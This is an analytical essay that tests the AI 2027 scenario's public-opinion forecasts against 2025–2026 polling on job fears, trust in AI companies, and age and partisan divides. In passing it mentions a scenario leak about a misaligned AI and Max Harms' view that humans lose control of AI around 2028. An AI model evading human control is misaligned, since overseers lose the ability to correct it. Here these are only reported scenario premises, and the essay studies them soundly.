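*Plan A* answers this mainly with money. A "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that its authors sympathise with a complete shutdown but think it would be unstable and few would accept it. In their view, a lasting agreement has to let AI keep advancing and give people something in return. They evidently doubt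 that fear of AI would hold a coalition together for a decade.

Alexander also mentions local objections. The deal confines the fastest growth to special economic zones, which has the added benefit of keeping 200-storey factories away from people's homes. Kyle Corbitt, a critic whom Zvi quotes, still found the politics naive, since he can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030. Zvi thinks they would if the economics worked out, but that assumes voters decide mainly on economic grounds.

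The remaining source of support Alexander describes is AI itself. Voters, politicians and the media use AI forecasters to see where each policy would lead, and this gives a rigid political system the will to act. He calls this the "excuse" for assuming political will. In 2021, Kokotajlo expected AI persuasion to trap people in their existing camps, but in Plan A, AI advice helps them agree. The advice works only if people trust the advisers and the advisers are trustworthy, which most voters could not easily check. This is probably the most speculative part of the plan's politics. Kokotajlo expects political factions to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" by 2037, so it is hard to say who would support the deal by then.

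### Shared and individual assumptions

| Scenario | What sets people off | What they do | Who responds | Does the course of AI change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | Propaganda, censorship, offensive chatbots | Join a movement that splits; share screenshots | Governments, with patchy rules; companies, by retraining chatbots | No |
| Yitz | AI films, chip shortage, job losses | Protest and call for federal action | The President, who caps OpenBrain's share of chips | Yes, mainly through war and depression |
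| CFG, "Decentralised mayhem" | Cybercrime and disinformation | Protest in major capitals | US, EU and China, which ban large open models | Only for open models |
| CFG, "Big AI" | Deepfake crises | Mostly keep using AI | US, which moves towards restricting open models | Control passes to a few companies |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Rapid AI progress and alarming incidents | Press candidates for answers | The President, who makes a deal with China | Yes, superintelligence comes ten years later |

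Public anger does not slow AI down on its own in any of these stories. A slowdown takes a chip shortage, a wave of cyberattacks or an unusually wise president, much as it takes a leak and a committee in AI 2027. People keep using AI while they object to it. In the stories that depend on an American decision, the president makes it, while Congress holds hearings or passes weak legislation.

Fear of job loss is less common across these scenarios than AI 2027 might suggest. Kokotajlo barely mentioned it in 2021, and Yitz treats jobs as one complaint among several. In "Decentralised mayhem", crime and disinformation cause the outrage.

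Other assumptions are specific to particular authors. The idea that AI will change what people think about AI comes mostly from Kokotajlo and appears in some form in all three scenarios he wrote or co-wrote. Only Yitz describes AI companies competing with ordinary buyers for a scarce product, and only CFG describes public outrage ending in a ban that benefits part of the industry. Plan A is the only scenario in which Americans elect a president while there is still time to choose among several worked-out plans.

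The agreement between these writers is weaker evidence than it looks because they did not work independently. Yitz borrowed AI 2027's company and technical assumptions, and CFG gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including AI 2027. They may all expect public anger to need outside help partly because they started from similar ideas about who controls AI. Yitz and the 2021 essay also leave out local politics, such as residents blocking a data centre at a planning meeting.

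## Fear of losing jobs

In *AI 2027*, Americans think of AI as a plot to take their jobs, and the White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance. This account doesn't separate losing work to AI, expecting to lose it, and wanting politicians to do something about it, though each can happen without the others. By late 2026, a large majority of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but the measured losses were small and fell mostly on people in their early twenties. How either the losses or the fear affects people's votes is less clear.

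### What people expect

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026. Seventy per cent thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents to the 2026 Bentley University and Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and only 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new ones, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

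Three more pollsters got similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) had the largest sample and covered the next 20 years. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) covered the next ten, and Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts job creation.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Answer | Earlier answer |
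|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 adults | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 56% in April 2025 |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | 56% think AI hurts US job creation | – |
| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 adults | 68% expect widespread job losses within ten years | – |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | 71% expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% in 2024 |
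| Gallup with Bentley University, 2026 | US adults | 79% expect fewer jobs over ten years | 73% in 2025 |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 adults | 65% see a high risk of many jobs being eliminated | – |

The questions differ too much to compare levels closely. The changes are more informative, because each pollster compared answers to its own question. Quinnipiac's 14-point rise is far more than sampling error could explain, but it is also at least twice as large as either of the other two. This may be because Quinnipiac's question has no time frame. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI would reduce the number of jobs by the mid-2030s could already tell Gallup so, but might have told Quinnipiac that AI would not make much difference.

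The fear also predates most of the evidence for it. *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (Marken and Nicola) describes an earlier Bentley-Gallup survey in which 75% already expected fewer jobs, and that share has risen only four points since. People without a bachelor's degree were more pessimistic than graduates (80% to 68%), even though language models mostly do office work. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer opportunities (71% and 73%). If people were mainly describing what AI had done at their own workplaces, office workers should have been more worried.

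Young adults' views have shifted the most. Among people aged 18 to 29, Gallup found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, and Pew Research Center found a rise from 61% to 73% in two years. Part of this is catching up, since young adults used to be less pessimistic than older adults. But Quinnipiac's youngest group, born from 1997 to 2008, is now the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities.

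Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. Quinnipiac asked 800 employed adults how concerned they were that AI might make their job obsolete. Ten per cent were very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned, while 48% were not concerned at all. The combined 30% compares with 24% in May 2023 and 21% in April 2025, so personal worry fell slightly before it rose (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

In *AI 2027*, many people in late 2026 fear that the next wave of AI will take their jobs. Three in ten workers could reasonably count as "many", but fear about the job market as a whole is more common. People can worry about job prospects for their children or their town while feeling quite safe in their own jobs.

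Job loss is also only one of several widespread fears. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) than of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. The poll followed public warnings from technology leaders, which may have raised some of these figures. Even so, a scenario looks too narrow if the public objects to AI mainly because of jobs until a leak gives it other reasons.

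### How many jobs have gone

The American labour market was strong in the autumn of 2026. Official figures show that unemployment fell from 4.2% in September to 4.1% in October and that employers added 165,000 jobs (*US labour market regains ground as job growth surges*, 2026). In the week ending 28 November, 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits (Carew, *US yields close to flat as investors await November jobs report*), the lowest weekly number in more than 57 years (CNA, *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO*). In AI 2027, unemployment rises by one percentage point in the year to October 2027. That is a small increase for such a dramatic story, but it would be a clear change from current conditions.

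Some employers do give AI as the reason for cutting jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts companies announce and the reasons they give. The German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) lists the firm's totals for AI as 20,992 cuts in November (28% of that month's total) and 142,393 since January. The eleven-month total is smaller than the number of people who filed for unemployment benefits in that quiet week in November.

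Total announced job cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). But the firm's Andy Challenger says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that insurers and consumer products makers now cite AI, as well as technology companies. The count of cuts attributed to AI is a rough guide at best, because a company might blame AI rather than admit to weak sales. It also leaves out people whom companies decide not to hire.

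Those missing hires are the best evidence of harm so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth, and the economists found no sign of widespread job displacement.

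The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed occupations kept pace with the rest, they would have 1.10 young workers for every one in 2022, but they have 0.89. The shortfall is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. AI 2027 describes turmoil among junior software engineers in late 2026, so it was right about the age group. But the pattern extends beyond software, because the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations and technology firms.

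Economists dispute how much of the employment gap for young workers AI has caused. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the first version of their paper in August 2025. The researchers concede that the gap shrinks when they control for the education levels of occupations, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to modelling choices.

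Some evidence points to AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it appears in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other researchers who found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain. A Brookings review describes research on AI and the labour market as "still in the first inning". It seems most likely that AI has a real but modest effect on young people's hiring, and the 19% is better treated as an upper estimate of that effect.

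Fear of job loss is therefore much more widespread than measured job loss. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, although total employment is growing. Gallup's question is about the next ten years, so current statistics can't prove them wrong. Young adults may also be reacting to their own experience, since their pessimism rose fastest and their hiring is weakest. But pessimism also rose among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84% in the Bentley-Gallup survey, and the payroll records show no comparable gap for experienced workers. Most of this older group's fear must come from the news, from using AI or from watching younger relatives look for work.

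### From fear to political demands

People who fear job losses might want retraining, higher benefits, limits on AI, fewer immigrants or a different government. In AI 2027, the public directs its anger at the AI company, but research on earlier automation gives some reason to doubt that people would do this.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied industrial robots and voting in western Europe. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that similar people held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. They used earlier jobs because a worker who had already lost a factory job to robots would otherwise look unexposed. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties. These parties campaign mainly on immigration and national identity, so these voters were not really asking for limits on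 robots.

In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments in which she told some American workers about the effect of automation on jobs and compared their answers with those of other workers. The information made people see automation as a bigger threat, but it did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for disruption in any of the three experiments, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs.

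The two sets of findings are compatible. The European voters had lived with robots for years, while Zhang's participants spent a few minutes with information about them. Losing work, or watching neighbours lose it, may change votes even if a warning does not. If so, today's polls are a poor guide to the politics of large job losses, which could be much angrier. Voters could also direct most of that anger at immigrants or trading partners rather than AI companies.

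This evidence only partly carries over to AI. AI threatens office workers, who may vote and organise differently from the factory workers robots replaced. Zhang's results concern trade, immigration and help for workers, so they are not a direct test of hostility towards the companies that build the technology. AI companies are also easier to blame than makers of industrial robots, which few people could name. They are famous, and some of their leaders have publicly warned about what they are building.

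Demand for protection can apparently grow even when people do not fear for their own jobs or dislike AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults in Britain and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it did not feel that their jobs were at greater risk, and they came to view the technology more positively, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy.

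Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue, although people widely expect it to transform the economy. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded whether participants signed petitions on Change.org, which takes slightly more commitment than answering a survey question. Participants knew little about AI and automation, but most were pessimistic about the effect on jobs, and many wanted government to act.

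Agreement between parties may partly explain the puzzle. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, majorities in every age, income and partisan group saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. A party cannot easily use a fear shared by both sides' supporters to win votes from its opponents unless it promises something they will not. A widespread fear can therefore have little effect on elections for a long time, then a large effect once one party takes a distinctive position.

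Fear for jobs has grown faster than the demand for regulation. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of people expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points, while the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by five points, from 69% to 74%. The second share started higher and had less room to grow. But most people already wanted more regulation before the recent surge of worry about jobs, so they presumably had other reasons for wanting it.

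### Whether training and insurance would contain the anger

The White House's mix of training, insurance and talk of a booming stock market can work only if it addresses what people fear, it reaches those who are losing out, and the public believes it.

torre.news' *Americans concerned over AI amid cost-of-living crisis* reports that 79% of the 2,716 people Blue Rose Research polled in March 2026 were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses. A credible government plan would address a concern that most people share, which counts in favour of the scenario.

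Reassurance can also lower fear, at least in a survey. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labour market, and their concerns fell. The information also shifted which policies they wanted, but in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. A White House that spoke optimistically about the economy might calm people without reducing their demands.

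In AI 2027, the stock market rises by 30% in 2026. The S&P 500 was up only 8% for the year by 3 December, according to CNA, so the market would be a weaker argument against the fear of losing jobs than it is in the story. Rising share prices would also do little for a young person who owns no shares and can't find a job.

Unemployment insurance is poorly suited to the current harm. In the United States it generally pays people who have lost a job, in proportion to what they used to earn, so a 23-year-old graduate who cannot find a first job has no claim. If AI affects employment mainly through hiring, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, many of those worst affected will get nothing. They will also be missing from the weekly benefit claims, so officials who watch those figures could easily underestimate the problem.

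Training has a related weakness, because the classroom courses that a government can set up quickly mostly teach codified knowledge, which AI reproduces well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and mentoring. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. Subsidised apprenticeships would suit this evidence better, but they need employers willing to take people on.

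Neither policy does much for people who are worried about someone else. In the Blue Rose Research poll, 79% feared that AI would leave young people entering the workforce with fewer opportunities. A parent with a secure job gains nothing directly from unemployment insurance and will probably judge the government by whether their children find work. This larger group would care more about a visible recovery in hiring than a promise of income after a layoff.

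Distrust is another obstacle. In the same poll, 64% agreed that things in America are "rigged for the elite". When CBS News asked, most Americans also doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. People with these views could easily see a training scheme as a way for the government to protect AI companies. In AI 2027 they would be right, because officials offer the scheme so that they can focus on winning the race.

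All of this evidence is indirect. A better test would be to describe a funded training and insurance scheme to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone how they feel about AI companies and whether they want AI development to slow down. If the scheme made people less worried about their income but no less hostile to the companies, the White House's plan in AI 2027 would have failed even with generous funding.

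AI 2027 does not depend on the White House's offer of unemployment insurance making AI popular. The scenario only requires that workers don't force a change of course before the October leak, and a period of weak hiring with few layoffs might well allow that. Young people who can't find a first job have no shared workplace to organise in and no employer to strike against. Unemployment insurance would help most if many established workers began to lose their jobs. But in the scenario, companies have nearly stopped hiring programmers by July 2027, a month before the White House makes its offer, so new graduates in the field would be among the first to find that the insurance doesn't cover them.

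## Disapproval of AI and of the companies that make it

People can expect AI to eliminate jobs without disliking AI or its makers, so the polls on jobs don't show how unpopular either is. *AI 2027* forecasts that both will be unpopular by the summer of 2027. If OpenAI is taken as the model for OpenBrain, the company's net rating falls from −24 just after the scenario came out to −35 in July 2027, a fairly modest drop of 11 points in about 27 months. Opinion of AI has fallen faster than that on some questions and hardly at all on others. Ratings of the companies have mostly changed less, and the largest set of these ratings is still net positive.

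### The trend since 2023

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned. That share reached 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including 52% in June 2026. Pew removed a short explanation of AI from the question after its 2021 survey, but the jump came later, so the change in wording can't explain it.

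On this measure, AI became unpopular within eight months and has stayed about equally unpopular for three years. The question may miss some later change, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer after becoming much more worried.

In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved until 2025, and although it fell in 2026, it is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Attitudes on these questions were still improving around the time *AI 2027* came out, so *AI 2027* could not have reached its forecast by extending this trend.

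Quinnipiac University has asked only twice about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, but the answers became much more negative. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm than good and 38% expected more good than harm. By March 2026, the figures were 55% and 34%, which moved the net from −6 to −21. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, a larger drop than the four-point fall among optimists, so most of the new pessimists had probably been undecided the year before.

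*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives similar results from the polling firm Morning Consult. In August 2025, 44% of Americans felt positively about AI and 27% felt negatively. By May 2026, both shares were 37%, so the net had fallen from +17 to zero in nine months. The share who felt very positively stayed at 18%, so the entire decline was in the share who felt somewhat positively. Over the same period, the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% to 36%.

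Three pollsters recorded a clear decline in opinion between 2025 and 2026, while Pew's measure of concern rose by only two points, which could be sampling error. Laughlin points out that trust in AI brands began to fall in late 2025, during a run of bad headlines about layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and deepfakes. These are plausible causes, but nobody has tested which of them mattered. None of them resembles the leak of a memo about a misaligned AI, so opinion can apparently worsen by 10 or 15 points in a year without such an event.

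### Comparing the net figures

Other pollsters have asked about AI only once or have not published a trend, but their results help show how the public sees it now. In a February 2026 poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans have little or no trust in AI and 35% trust it. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters by telephone and online from 27 February to 3 March and found the net rating of −20 mentioned earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters in April, most of them by telephone, and found that 43% viewed AI favourably and 54% unfavourably. The October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos used a panel of adults whom Ipsos recruits at random. According to The Pulse of NH, 42% of respondents called AI good for society and 57% called it bad, with 2% choosing "extremely good" and 17% "extremely bad".

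| Pollster and date | What the question contrasts | Positive | Negative | Neither | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Excited or concerned | 9% | 52% | 38% | −43 |
| Gallup with Bentley University, 2026 | More good or more harm | 9% | 39% | 52% | −30 |
| YouGov, February 2026 | Trust or distrust | 35% | 58% | 7% | −23 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Good or harm in daily life | 34% | 55% | 11% | −21 |
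| NBC News, March 2026 | Positive or negative feelings | 26% | 46% | 27% | −20 |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | 1% | −15 |
| Fox News, April 2026 | Favourable or unfavourable | 43% | 54% | 3% | −11 |
| Morning Consult, May 2026 | Positive or negative feelings | 37% | 37% | 26% | 0 |

These net figures range from −43 to zero and do not form a trend. They differ largely because the polls ask different questions. Pew and Gallup both offer a balanced answer, which attracts many people who might otherwise choose the positive one. The positive share ranges from 9% to 43%, but the negative share ranges only from 37% to 58%. "Roughly half of Americans have a negative view of AI" is therefore a safer summary than any single net figure.

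NBC and Fox polled the same kind of voters seven weeks apart, and their results show how much the middle option matters. Gizmodo reported that NBC recorded 27% as neutral, while only 3% gave Fox neither a favourable nor an unfavourable answer. Fox's favourable share was 17 points higher than NBC's, but its unfavourable share was only 8 points higher. If opinion was the same in both polls, about two-thirds of the neutral voters leaned towards AI when they had less room to stay neutral. This suggests that people without a firm view are not secretly hostile to AI, though such soft support could easily disappear.

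NBC's poll also led to headlines that AI was less popular than Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that had been the target of months of protests. Gizmodo gives President Trump's net rating as −19. The Democratic Party's was −22, with 30% favourable and 52% negative, according to Fortune (2026). With 1,000 interviews, the differences between these ratings and AI's −20 are well within sampling error, so AI's exact rank means little. It was about as unpopular as the President and the opposition party.

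In contrast to the other polls, Navigator Research found that 49% of Americans have a favourable view of AI. Net favourability was +17 among Republicans, +2 among Democrats and −8 among independents. This result is hard to reconcile with the others, unless the poll was taken before opinion turned against AI or its sample was unusually friendly to technology.

### Ratings of the companies

OpenBrain's −35 is a company rating, so it is best compared with ratings of real companies. Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust each brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", with an option for those who do not know. The table shows the total trusting and total distrusting answers from March and April 2026, and the change in net trust over the year to April. OpenBrain's row is fictional and uses approval instead of trust.

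| Company or brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +6.0 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +1.4 |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about −2 | −5.5 |
| OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, July 2027 | 25% | 60% | 15% | −35 | – |

OpenAI's rating is 44 points above OpenBrain's. Americans tend to give companies the benefit of the doubt, so a score of zero isn't neutral on this question, and the gap shouldn't be taken at face value as evidence that the forecast was far too pessimistic. AI has the tenth-highest level of distrust among the 198 brand categories that Morning Consult tracks, just ahead of social media. On average, only about a third of the people who have heard of a tobacco brand distrust it. For xAI the share is 37%,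 the fifth highest among more than 3,000 brands. Disapproval of 60% would be far outside the normal range for this question.

The choice of question makes a difference as large as the forecast itself. OpenAI's net trust has fallen by 2.2 points in a year, so Morning Consult must have had it at about +11 in April 2025. At about the same time, the AI Futures Project put OpenAI at −24. The two ratings of one company differ by

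$$11 - (-24) = 35 \text{ points}$$

which happens to equal OpenBrain's entire deficit. A critic could use Morning Consult's figures to argue that *AI 2027* started from the wrong place, and its authors could use their own to argue that they are nearly there. Both would be comparing different questions.

Changes within a single series are more useful. The forecast requires a fall of 11 points in 27 months, or about 5 points a year, which is more than twice as fast as OpenAI's decline in Morning Consult's data. But the average for the ten leading AI brands rose to about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026, a rate of about 7 points a year. Six months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Gemini's rise shows that not every company is declining.

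Many people have no opinion yet. For OpenAI to match OpenBrain's split, 29 points of its undecided share and about 7 points of its current supporters would have to turn against it. Laughlin cautions that these "are not hardened opinions". Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT, but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude and 51% of xAI's Grok. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked for strong feelings about particular AI companies, most people had little to say because they could not tell the companies apart. OpenBrain, with only 15% unsure, is much better known than most of its real counterparts, which is reasonable for a company that has just announced artificial general intelligence. A large change in net approval is also more plausible when so many people are undecided.

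People also seem to like the products more than the companies. ChatGPT has a net trust of +18 in the United States, twice OpenAI's. In May, Morning Consult asked whether people trust "AI companies" as a group to use AI responsibly, and the net was −14. Large tech companies scored −18 and the federal government −28. A chatbot's popularity may protect a company known mainly for that chatbot, but the company could lose this protection if it became a symbol of the whole industry, as OpenBrain does.

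Fear for jobs is only part of the current discontent with AI companies. Morning Consult showed people 16 criticisms of American AI companies. People most often agreed that their products have spread misinformation (39%) and that they threaten people's jobs (38%). About three in ten agreed that the companies put profit before the public good, move too fast or have too much influence. Only 12% agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. No criticism had majority support, so a company that eased fears about jobs would still face most of the others.

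Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in a ranking of the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America, published by Axios (2026). The Harris Poll (2026) surveyed 18,523 people online in February and March. Respondents rated only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, on six aspects of reputation, and each company received about 325 ratings. The ranking therefore mostly leaves out the nearly three-quarters of Americans who have no opinion of Anthropic, but it shows that people who know the company tend to think well of it. Anthropic has no earlier rank to compare, because it was new to the list in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

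The heads of these companies have much lower ratings. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) lists two polls for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a net rating of −16 among 541 registered voters in June 2025 and −36 in a later poll. Sundar Pichai of Google went from −34 to −38, even though Gemini is the best-rated AI brand in Morning Consult's data. Altman's −36 is almost the same as OpenBrain's rating, but it is for a person and comes from polling for an advocacy group. It does at least show that voters will rate an AI executive this low.

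### Young adults

In 2023, young adults were less hostile to AI than older adults, but they are now more hostile on most questions. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who believe AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Their views had already begun to worsen in 2025, when the share among all adults was still low.

This changes how the Bentley-Gallup trend looks for everyone else. If people aged 18 to 29 are about a fifth of all adults, the share of those aged 30 and over who see more harm than good was

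$$\frac{40 - 0.2 \times 30}{0.8} = 42.5\% \text{ in 2023 and } \frac{39 - 0.2 \times 47}{0.8} = 37\% \text{ in 2026}$$

Older adults also became more negative in the past year, from about 30% to 37%, but are probably still a little less negative than in 2023. The overall figure is back where it started mainly because young people have become so much more negative.

Other polls also find that young people view AI more negatively. In NBC's survey, AI's net rating among voters aged 18 to 34 was −44, according to Alberto, compared with −20 overall. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, as did 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 or over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that young adults have also become less excited about AI. Alberto also cites a survey of people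 aged 14 to 29 by Gallup and two partners, in which 31% felt angry about AI, up nine points in a year, and 22% felt excited, down 14 points.

The oldest adults, like the youngest, are sceptical of AI. In Morning Consult's data, net trust in AI brands is lowest among Generation Z, at about +4, peaks at about +18 among millennials, and then falls with age to about +9 among baby boomers. Nearly half of people aged 65 and over do not trust AI at all. Young adults stand out more for thinking AI harmful than for being worried about it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, Generation Z was no more concerned about AI than older generations, with 35% "very concerned" compared with 39% of baby boomers.

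Women and people on lower incomes are also more negative. In Quinnipiac's poll, 44% of women were very concerned, compared with 32% of men. Fox found that 54% of voters in households with incomes of at least $100,000 had a favourable view, while 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable one. Morning Consult puts net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly at −22 among people earning less than $50,000 and +11 among those earning $100,000 or more. Higher earners, who are the most likely to own shares and so to be reassured by a booming stock market, are already the least hostile.

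### Republicans and Democrats

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). Since then, Democrats have become the more worried party. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 42% of independents and 28% of Republicans. In the October poll, 63% of Democrats and 58% of independents called AI bad for society, while Republicans called it good by 51% to 47%.

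Opposite changes among Democrats and Republicans can cancel out in the national figures. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed and was 46% in August.

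Republicans and Democrats also disagree about particular companies. In the Axios ranking, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only one point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may be reassuring his supporters. The timing fits, since Trump returned to office in January 2025, but part of the gap may be due to age, because younger voters lean left.

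If voters take their cue from the President, a rating of −35 becomes harder to reach. In *AI 2027*, the President backs OpenBrain, and the story does not break the company's rating down by party. Suppose that his party makes up a third of the public and is evenly split on the company. The other two-thirds would then need an average rating of

$$\frac{-35}{2/3} = -52.5$$

for instance 22% approving and 75% disapproving. This is a good deal more hostile than Democrats and independents were towards AI in October. The forecast probably requires many of the President's own supporters to turn against the company as well. That could happen, since Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. But opinion could also harden along party lines, leaving a company detested by one side and tolerated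 by the other, with a net rating well above −35.

### Scoring the forecast

The AI Futures Project has not scored the scenario's predictions about public opinion. Its grading of the predictions for 2025 covers benchmark results, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, revenue, valuations, the effect of AI on research speed, and computing power. The simplest explanation for the omission is that the scenario's first claims about the public are set in late 2026, so none was due. But the list of measures that the project said it would track closely during 2026 does not include public opinion either.

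In January, the AI Futures Project announced a survey for 2026 that invites participants to predict public opinion, along with benchmark scores and revenues. Epoch AI, a research institute that helped analyse the previous year's survey, describes it as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". These surveys test how well forecasters in general predict the coming year, so they will not settle whether a leading AI company's net approval ends up at −35.

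The date of any test is also uncertain. If progress continues at its slower pace so far, the capabilities forecast for July 2027 would arrive around September 2028. A reading of −25 for OpenAI in the summer of 2027 would then be too early to count against the forecast, and −35 would mean that the public had turned against the company sooner than forecast.

The fairest test would repeat the question on which OpenAI scored −24 in 2025 and report how many people had no opinion. Someone would still have to decide which real company counts as OpenBrain. The scenario defines it only as the leader, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project's own grading puts the real lead at no more than two months. In Morning Consult's figures, choosing Gemini instead of OpenAI would raise the starting point by 14 points, more than the whole decline that the scenario forecasts.

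## Use, attachment and the case for more enthusiasm

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain becomes less popular as its products become more useful. Some critics find this odd and expect useful products to win people over. Max Harms made this point most directly in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Harms was giving his own views, not the institute's. In the future he considers most likely, most people approve of AI in about 2028, even though humans are losing control of it at that time.

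### What Harms predicts

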